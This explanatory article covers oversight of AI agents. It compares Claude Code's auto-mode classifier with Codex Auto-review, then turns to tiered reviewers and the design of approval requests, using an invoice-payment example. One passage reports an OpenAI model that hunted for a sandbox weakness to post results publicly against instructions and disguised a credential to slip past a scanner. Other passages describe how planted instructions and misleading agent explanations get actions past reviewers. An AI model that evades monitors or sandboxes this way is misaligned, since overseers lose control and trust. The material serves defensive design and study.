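*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that something outside the model has to enforce an agent's limits, because the agent may not follow its instructions. The paper gives two reasons why an agent might evade supervision. The agent's training text contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, and later trial-and-error training may have rewarded it for getting past a human or automated check.

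Their argument rests mainly on what the EU's AI Act legally requires, but OpenAI's engineers reached a similar conclusion from running a product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. They therefore give approval decisions to a separate agent that has no other task.

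A checkpoint counts as outside only if the agent cannot reach the tool without passing through it and has no permission to change its rules. If the invoice agent can open a browser and has the password to the bank's website, it can pay a supplier without calling "make payment". Only the gateway that runs the checks should therefore hold the password. Codex has a similar barrier, a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the computer's operating system enforces this sandbox.

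A separate reviewer model may not be independent of the agent it reviews, because two models from the same developer may share blind spots. Separation therefore probably protects better against an agent that argues its way past a check than against a mistake both models would make.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the most fully documented automated reviewer. In its "auto mode", a model reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version.

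Most calls never reach the reviewing model. Claude Code has a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and users can add rules of their own. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python script, because it would let the agent do almost anything without review. Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because version control keeps a history of changes that the user can inspect and reverse later.

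The model, called the transcript classifier, reviews the remaining actions: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and launches of further agents. It works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again in the second stage and is told to reason carefully. Both stages use almost the same prompt, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

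That prompt directs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect rather than by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. It then applies a short list of exceptions and checks whether the user authorised the action. Users can edit the block rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted places.

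The test of authorisation is strict, because an action can serve the user's goal without the user having agreed to it. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked Claude to cancel "my job". Claude looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

### What the classifier can and can't read

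The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't sway the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could plant instructions in files and web pages. If a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

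Without the tool results, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

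An accounts department couldn't use this design unchanged. Its standing instruction is to pay valid invoices, but whether an invoice is valid depends on the purchase order and the supplier's record, which reach the agent as tool results. The gateway can fetch those facts directly from the accounts system and pass them to the reviewer without the email or the agent's commentary.

A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and lets the text through. To succeed, an attacker would have to get past this scan or its warning, redirect the agent, and then have the agent's action accepted as matching the user's request by a classifier that never read the attacker's text.

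### Work handed to other agents

In Claude Code, an agent can delegate part of its task to a subagent. In the subagent's run, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction at the handover, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison, and can refuse it.

The classifier checks again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it. It reviews the subagent's whole history of actions, and if it finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. The warning can keep the first agent from relying on bad work, but it comes too late to stop the subagent's actions. Anthropic's current documentation also describes a check on each message that one agent sends to another.

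### After a block

A single blocked action doesn't stop the run. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and consults the user. If Claude Code is running unattended, it ends the process instead.

The two limits catch different problems. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest that either the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden or the classifier keeps making the same mistake about one situation, and a person can find out which. Twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, so the limit on total blocks mostly affects very long sessions.

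### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also allows some actions that the first stage had correctly blocked. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to complete its task. It is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of those 52 actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed,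 and if those are also harder for a model to detect, the true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version that was a net improvement. The same error could affect the invoice agent, because "pay this supplier" could be mistaken for consent to change the supplier's bank account.

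The rates are more informative when combined with a base rate. Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful and the first two rows of the table apply.

| | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 9 | 1 | 849 | About 1 in 92 |
| Both stages | 8 | 2 | 40 | About 1 in 6 |

With both stages, five out of six blocks are false alarms. This is tolerable in a coding session because a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

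The table also shows why a person shouldn't replace the second stage. A clerk who spent ninety seconds on each of the 858 actions that the first stage blocks would need more than 21 hours. If she caught half of the harmful ones, she would stop about five, whereas the second stage stops eight. Reviewing only the 48 actions that both stages block would take her a little over an hour, but if she can release them, she may release some of the eight harmful ones.

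Anthropic regards auto mode as a large improvement on running without any approvals, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Changes in August and October 2026

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic justified the change partly with a study in which auto mode blocked dangerous commands far more often than paid human testers did. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code now start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations using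 its health-privacy configuration.

The announcement also says that the classifier now has a category of hard denials that it should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This resembles the invoice agent's refusal tier, except that the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category. Deny rules that match particular commands don't depend on the model's judgement, and Claude Code enforces them in every mode.

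Other changes give the classifier facts that it lacked in March. Before the agent publishes code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the project, so it can determine what would be lost. Both facts come from the system rather than the agent's own account, so they replace some of the information lost by hiding tool results without exposing the classifier to persuasion again.

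Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic attacks before and after these improvements. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of them while making the improvements, so a set it never received is a better test. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. These miss rates aren't comparable with the 17% for the 52 real actions, because those actions came from an agent trying to help, while Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious.

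Some customers supplement the model with fixed rules or human review. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of them for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when he works on production systems. These accounts illustrate how to divide review among rules, models and people, but they don't show how often the classifier fails, because vendors choose the customers they write about.

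### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

Codex starts from a sandbox instead of a list of safe tools. The agent needs no approval while it stays within the files and network addresses the sandbox permits. It has to ask before crossing that boundary, and since April 2026 users have been able to let a second agent, Auto-review, answer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would all have interrupted somebody under manual approval, but Auto-review judged them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

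| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a model's review | Read-only tools, edits in the project folder, narrow user rules | Whatever the sandbox and other permissions already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, tool calls, some facts about the project | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| When the system stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |

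According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer can also make its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier about where a file name or job number came from. It also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written to influence it. OpenAI shows the reviewer the agent's visible updates but not its hidden reasoning, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

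Neither company's published figures show which approach is better. OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of cases in which the agent went too far, and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but these rates are hard to compare because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's 52 were real. Auto-review also denied 99.3% of attacks that planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the additional misses weren't serious.

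Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a Codex agent with Auto-review. Most of this difference seems to come from the agents rather than the reviewers. Without any reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Against the OpenAI model, 19.03% succeeded without a reviewer, so Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the successes. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before the results appeared.

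OpenAI also lets users approve an action the reviewer denied. The approval covers one retry of the exact same action. The reviewer checks the retry too, taking the approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy forbids users from overriding that kind of denial.

A weakness of OpenAI's Auto-review is that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so its protection depends on where the company draws the boundary. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". When the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adding narrow permissions for common safe work rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. An accounts department could likewise write a precise rule for small payments to established accounts instead of asking a model about 180 of them a day.

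### Tiers of reviewers in healthcare

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design in which language models play experts in three tiers, modelled on the way a hospital passes difficult cases from a nurse to a physician to a specialist. One program selects the kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns each expert to a tier. The first tier has at most three experts, the second at most two and the third at most one.

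Each expert gives a risk level, a confidence score, reasons and a recommendation on whether to escalate. A case can move up a tier if one expert recommends it or the tier agrees as a group, but the next tier may reject the escalation and send the case back with comments. A final model combines the opinions into an answer. The system can also request a human clinician. It often did so when its experts were confident that a case was dangerous, and a rule that escalated only uncertain cases would have missed these.

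The system beat the other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. On medical triage, it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the next best method using the same model. Removing the first tier hurt performance most. Placing the strongest models in that tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. The first stage of auto mode matters for the same reason, since an action it passes never reaches the second. To compensate, it blocks more than necessary, which requires a more cautious instruction but not a stronger model.

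The evidence from doctors is limited. Six doctors assessed the system on 20 triage cases, and adding expert feedback raised its accuracy from 40% to 60%, a difference of four cases. They agreed moderately on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* tested the system on answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether the system could stop an agent's tool actions in time.

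Later healthcare proposals use fixed conditions for more of the escalation. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) describes a design for hospital information systems that sends a case to a person if its risk tier is high or the system has missed a service deadline, even if no model recommends it.

### Checking sequences as well as single actions

A reviewer that judges each action correctly can still let a harmful run through. OpenAI found this with a model it had built to work unattended for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the model behaved in limited internal use.

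In one test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to an internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. In another case, an automated scanner blocked the model from using a credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it, and carried on. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved their purpose.

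The model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. A classifier that reads only tool calls, like Anthropic's, wouldn't have had this evidence. Anthropic accepts this limitation and treats monitoring of an agent's reasoning as a complement. Such monitoring can catch an agent whose individual actions look harmless, but if the agent hides its motives, action checks can still stop it.

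OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the model appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gave no rates, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the test shows that such a monitor can help but not how reliable it is.

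Several checks in the coding products already cover more than one action. The limit of three consecutive blocks detects persistence, and auto mode's classifier can connect a script with the earlier command that wrote it. For the invoice agent, the relevant actions may span several runs. A thief might send an email on Monday to change the supplier's phone number, another on Wednesday to change the bank account, and an invoice on Friday. The monitor needs the supplier's recent history as well as the current run, because it would miss the connection if it started afresh with each invoice.

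If the monitor reads the log every five minutes, a payment can go out before the monitor sees any record of it. The gateway should hold an irreversible action until the monitor has read the log up to that point, while letting reversible actions continue.

### When the reviewer gives no answer

An automated reviewer can fail to respond because a connection breaks or the model takes too long. The company has to decide beforehand whether to allow or deny an action when this happens. Claude Code can have Anthropic's servers review its actions, and according to Anthropic's documentation, it denies an action if they return no verdict. This is the right default for the invoice agent's payments and outgoing messages, since otherwise anyone who can overload the reviewer can get them through without review.

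A timeout still shouldn't appear as a refusal in the agent's log or in the statistics. Codex reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The agent can then try again later instead of abandoning a legitimate payment or looking for another way to make it. If the company counted timeouts as blocks, network problems would look like a rise in dangerous behaviour.

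People fail to answer for more ordinary reasons, too. The clerk may be at lunch or have finished her shift. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a constructed hospital example in which an agent places a patient's follow-up in the nurses' queue with low priority, and it is missed at the change of shift. A monitor tracks how long the handover has been waiting and escalates the case. The same arrangement would suit held payments, with a deadline based on when delay starts to do harm. If an invoice is due on Friday, the request might go to the clerk on Tuesday, to her deputy on Wednesday afternoon and to the head of accounts on Thursday.

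If nobody has answered by the final deadline, the request should expire without running. Otherwise, the action could go ahead without the clerk's approval, leaving the clerk with only a veto. Expiry can also cause harm, and Nannini and colleagues recommend documenting the consequences of not acting as well as those of acting. If an invoice is paid late, the company can usually pay a late fee. In a hospital or a power station, doing nothing may be dangerous, so the expired request needs a safe fallback or a person on duty.

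When an agent runs unattended, its developer needs to decide in advance how requests for approval will be handled. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code, when started from a script, deny any action that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or program to review it. A company that runs an invoice agent overnight could instead hold these requests for a person to review in the morning, provided the held actions don't block the rest of the work.

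### Continuing other work while one action waits

Nannini and colleagues propose that while one action waits for an answer, the system should trace which planned actions depend on it, suspend those, and let the others continue. They argue that organisations would otherwise be tempted to reduce oversight to avoid delays. When the answer arrives, the system should check the suspended actions again before running them.

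In the £4,200 example, the clerk must approve the change of bank details before the agent can pay the invoice and mark it as settled. Meanwhile, the agent can draft a reply confirming receipt and process the day's other 299 invoices.

Nannini and colleagues suspend only actions that use data from the held action's result, which is too narrow for this case. The agent could read the new account number from the invoice and pay into that account, or it could pay into the old one, and neither payment would need any output from the held change. Both payments should wait, because the clerk is still trying to find out which account is genuine. A workable rule is to hold all payments to the supplier until she has decided.

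The second check matters because the facts can change during the wait. Suppose the clerk reaches the supplier on Thursday and approves the account. By then a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have cancelled it. If the system released the payment the agent prepared on Tuesday, the company could pay £4,200 twice.

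## What an approval request should show

While the change of bank details waits for the clerk, so does every payment to that supplier. She hasn't read the email or followed the run, so her decision depends on what the approval request shows her. A bad request might look like this:

> **The invoice agent needs your approval**
>
> Update supplier record: Harlow Packaging. The supplier has moved to a new bank, and I have checked the details against its latest invoice. This is a routine change that will let us pay on time.
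>
> Approve | Always approve | Reject

The agent did check the details against the invoice, but a thief may have written the invoice, and nothing on the screen would make the clerk suspect this.

### What the clerk needs to know

Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "allow this action?" repeats an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority for them. Here, a person takes the program's place. A stranger who can't edit the company's supplier records may send an email that leads the invoice agent to edit them. If the clerk approves the request above, the stranger also gets to use her authority. She can't tell, because the request doesn't show what authority she is lending or who would benefit.

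They propose a fuller "reviewable unit" for the person to judge. It contains the operation, the system that will carry it out, the exact arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request, the scope of what was delegated to the agent, and a limited set of answers. They derived this list from a literature review and didn't test it on reviewers.

The clerk also needs to know what the action will change, whether anyone can undo the change and why the system held the action. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agents on long tasks, gives its human reviewers the state before and after an action and the difference between the two. A held action hasn't run yet, so the system has to predict the later state or try the action out. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design for coding agents that runs a command, reports its effects to a language model acting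 as the approver, and keeps the result only if the model allows it. A company can't try out a bank transfer this way, but it can easily compare two versions of a supplier's record.

A better request for the same change would contain these facts, all invented:

| Item | What the clerk sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Replace the bank account for Harlow Packaging in the accounts system | Held tool call |
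| Account now | 00-12-34, 10203040, unchanged since March 2021 | Accounts system |
| Account afterwards | 00-56-78, 50607080 | Held tool call |
| Consequence | All later payments to this supplier go to the new account. A £4,200 invoice is waiting. | Accounts system |
| Who asked | Nobody at the company. An invoice attached to an email reads: "Please note our new bank details." | Mail server |
| Sender | billing@harlow-pkg.example, which has never written before. The address on record is accounts@harlowpackaging.example. | Mail server, accounts system |
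| Agent's task | Pay valid invoices. This does not cover changing bank details. | Company's instruction |
| Data leaving the company | None | Held tool call |
| Can we undo it? | The record, yes. Money paid to a false account, probably not. | Tier table |
| Why it is on hold | Every change of bank details needs approval | Tier table |
| Required check | Ring 01632 960118, on record since 2019. Ask the supplier to read out its account number. | Accounts system |
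| Agent's explanation | Unverified. Click to open. | Agent |
| Answers | Approve once, edit, refuse, ask a question, pass to the head of accounts | Approval system |
| Time limit | Request expires on Friday at noon. An approval lasts one hour. | Approval system |

"Update supplier record" could refer to a new postal address, so the better request names the field and gives the old and new values. The old account has been on the record for more than five years, which makes the change unusual. Stating the consequence matters even more, because the bad request makes a change that redirects money look like record-keeping.

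The bad request also states the agent's conclusion that the supplier has changed banks. The better one shows the evidence for it, one sentence in an invoice from an unfamiliar email address. Suppliers do change addresses, so this doesn't prove fraud, but it gives the clerk a reason to be careful. She can also see that neither a colleague nor the agent's standing task authorised the change.

If the request doesn't state the required check, a conscientious clerk might just compare the new account with the invoice, as the agent did, which is useless. The telephone number comes with a date because a thief may have changed the number first. The supplier should read out the account number because a busy person may simply say yes if the clerk reads it to them.

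The two-part answer about undoing the change avoids a problem with simpler labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests colour-coding reversibility, with green for easily undone actions and red for irreversible ones. A change of bank details would plausibly be marked green, although the payments that follow it should be red.

The better request takes longer to read. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends highlighting the main factors and storing the full context where the reviewer can open it. In this request, the main factors are the two accounts, the consequence, the sender and the required check.

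### Showing how earlier steps lead to the result

An approval request can describe the held action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

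They tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless actions.

| What the volunteers saw | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
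| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around their consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer misses, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. Half of the actions were harmful, far more than a clerk would meet at work, so miss rates in an accounts department may be higher.

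The consequence statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. For the invoice agent, such a chain could be changing a supplier's phone number on Monday and its account on Wednesday. The request should list the earlier changes to the supplier's record and link each one to its log entry.

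The accuracy of a consequence statement also depends on the program that writes it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so it would have omitted about one in nine from the reviewer's screen. Hossain and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from evidence of safety, and the approval request should do the same. If the mail server is down, the clerk should see "sender unknown", not a blank line.

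### How much weight to give the agent's explanation

The agent's reasoning may include useful information, such as where it found the new account or why it treated the invoice as genuine. AWS considers it a mistake to leave this reasoning out, because the reviewer then has too little context. But experiments on AI advice suggest that a written explanation makes people more willing to accept a proposal without making them better at rejecting a wrong one.

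*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in an experiment that explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which people had chosen correctly before the AI suggested a wrong answer. In those cases, people without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time.

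Evidence that people can check seems to help them more than explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. None of these experiments involved approving an agent's payments, but the clerk, like the participants, must decide whether to accept a proposal that comes with reasons.

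An agent's description of its action can also be false. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) asked 15 language models to approve or refuse actions. In one case, a compromised agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they read only the agent's description, but refused it when they read a card built from the actual tool call. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card.

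The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless actions, whereas they refused none when shown the description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, so the results are good evidence for designing automated reviewers but weaker evidence about clerks.

Their card keeps the agent's explanation in a closed box labelled untrusted. Removing the box made almost no difference for the language models. In a simulation of a person who believes whatever the agent writes, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the explanation available and 5% without it. The simulation assumes the trust it is meant to examine, but together with the experiments on advice, it supports caution. The clerk should first read facts from the accounts system and mail server, then open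 the agent's explanation if she needs to know where to look next.

The agent must also be unable to alter the display. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reads the pending action from the form the agent is about to submit. It shows whether details such as the recipient came from the user or from a web page, and it draws the request outside the page so that the page can't alter it. In 24 test scenarios, this reduced the attack success rate from at least 68% to zero for every model tested. A simulated approver made the decisions, so the test shows that the card was accurate but not that people would read it.

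### The answers on offer

A clerk who can only approve or reject has no good answer when one detail is wrong or she needs to know more. Five answers cover most cases:

- **Approve once** runs this action and no other.
- **Edit** lets her correct a detail. *AgentClick* (2026) has separate editing screens for emails, plans and code. The system must treat the edited version as a new action and check it against the rules again, since raising a payment from £4,200 to £6,000 would move it into the refused tier.
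- **Refuse with a reason** stops the action. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the reason goes back to the agent. "Supplier denies changing bank" and "I couldn't reach the supplier" should be separate reasons, because only the first suggests fraud.
- **Ask** keeps the action on hold while the clerk gets more information. If the agent replies, its reply is still unverified.
- **Pass on** sends the request and everything the clerk has found to somebody with more knowledge or authority.

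AgentClick can also save a user's corrections to the agent's memory for later sessions. That is convenient for the wording of emails, but a correction to one supplier's account shouldn't become an instruction about other suppliers.

### The danger of "don't ask again"

The "always approve" button in the bad request turns a decision about one bank account into permission for changes the clerk has never examined. AWS advises against any permission that covers a whole type of action without limits on its details, because it removes human oversight from every action of that type. AWS accepts narrow standing permissions for routine work if somebody can audit and revoke them, and if higher-risk actions are excluded or need regular reconfirmation.

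Kodathala and colleagues give a more exact design. When a person ticks "allow similar", later actions can differ from the approved one only in free text, up to a length limit, and in amount, up to a cap, so recipients and accounts can never vary. The permission also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time. In their simulation, attempts to stretch a permission to a new recipient succeeded against a fairly careful approver 20% of the time without this option and never with it. Against a careless approver, the option raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses.

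People may not use standing permissions as designers expect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of overreaching actions stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that set rules than in the group that approved each action.

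Broad "allow" rules explain little of this. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people with rules approved so much. But it suggests that a company shouldn't expect standing rules to protect it if they mostly send the decision back to the same person.

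The clerk might allow the invoice agent to make four more payments this month, of up to £600 each, to one supplier's established account. She should never be able to give it standing permission for changes to bank details.

### Tying the approval to one action

The clerk's approval is worthless if the agent can change the account number after she clicks. The system should therefore store the exact action she saw and run that stored version. It can also compute a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes, and reject any action whose digest differs. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments, where the code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee and becomes invalid if either changes.

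Many agent frameworks don't ensure by default that the approved action is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues could measure the link between approval and action in eight frameworks or approval mechanisms, and in four of them the action could be changed after it was approved. Developers can close such gaps themselves, so this doesn't mean that half of all deployed agents are vulnerable.

For the change of bank details, the stored action should include both the old and new accounts. The system can then detect whether a colleague changed the record while the request was pending and, if so, ask the clerk again.

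An approval should also work only once. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an approved action ran twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the run. If the action were a payment, the supplier would be paid twice. A broken connection can also leave the agent unsure whether its first attempt succeeded. For retries, Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a developer of enterprise AI products, recommends that an identical request return the original tracking number instead of creating another request.

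The example sets a one-hour limit because an unused approval becomes less reliable as circumstances change. A time limit alone is crude, though. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission can remain formally valid after the task has ended or the user has changed the instructions. If the company cancels the £4,200 invoice ten minutes after the clerk approves its payment, the cancellation should also end the approval.

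### Stronger proof and second approvers

If the invoice agent can control a browser where the clerk is signed in, it may be able to click "approve" itself. Biometric Update suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, but riskier ones need something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a passkey. A passkey is a credential on a person's device, which they typically unlock with a fingerprint or PIN.

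Moving the approval to a separate phone may add less protection than it seems to. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a trustworthy confirmation screen on the agent's own computer gave the same results as a phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the phone didn't cause the three differences. But no test included an attacker who had taken over the computer's display. A phone is therefore most useful when that could happen, or when the company may later have to prove to an outsider who approved the action. Changes to bank details probably justify a passkey because they are infrequent and a false approval can be expensive.

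Stronger proof of identity doesn't help if the authorized approver makes the wrong decision. A second approver might help, but how much depends on how good the first check was. In the earlier example of $8 reviews and $50,000 losses, a first reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions leaves an expected loss of $25 per action. A second reviewer who independently catches half of the rest saves $12.50, which is more than the review costs. If the first reviewer calls the supplier and catches 90%, only $5 of expected loss remains, and the second review saves $2.50, which is less than it costs.

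The calculation assumes that the second reviewer doesn't simply trust the first and that the two don't rely on the same misleading screen. It also leaves out dishonesty. A clerk working with a thief can report a phone call that never took place, so a second reviewer is worth having wherever one employee could otherwise send money to an account of their choice.

The company can arrange this without asking two people to approve every change. The clerk rings the supplier and approves the new account, and a different person approves the first payment to it. The payment approval request should show the date of the change, the number the clerk rang and the supplier's answer. If it showed only that the clerk had approved the account, the second approver would have little to judge except the clerk's reputation.

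## What a live view of running agents should show

The clerk gets an approval request only when the system holds an action. While she calls Harlow Packaging about its bank account, the other runs continue, and some can go wrong without triggering a hold. An agent may spend an hour trying to open the same broken attachment, or misread the due date on every invoice from one supplier. The runtime view has to show such problems while she can still act on them. Developers rarely watch their coding agents continuously, and the clerk has other work too, so the view must make sense to someone who has just turned to it from another task.

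The supervisor will have roughly five questions: what the agent is doing, why, what it will do next, how certain that next step is, and whether she can still stop it.

### Three levels of awareness

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators call a person's knowledge of a changing environment "situation awareness". Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The clerk might notice that somebody changed a supplier's account this morning and that a payment to this supplier is due. She would then understand that the money will go to an unconfirmed account, and expect it to leave at two o'clock.

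Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted the three levels to people who supervise robots. Their model describes what a display should tell the operator about the agent. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the results it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. Most of the clerk's questions fit into this model:

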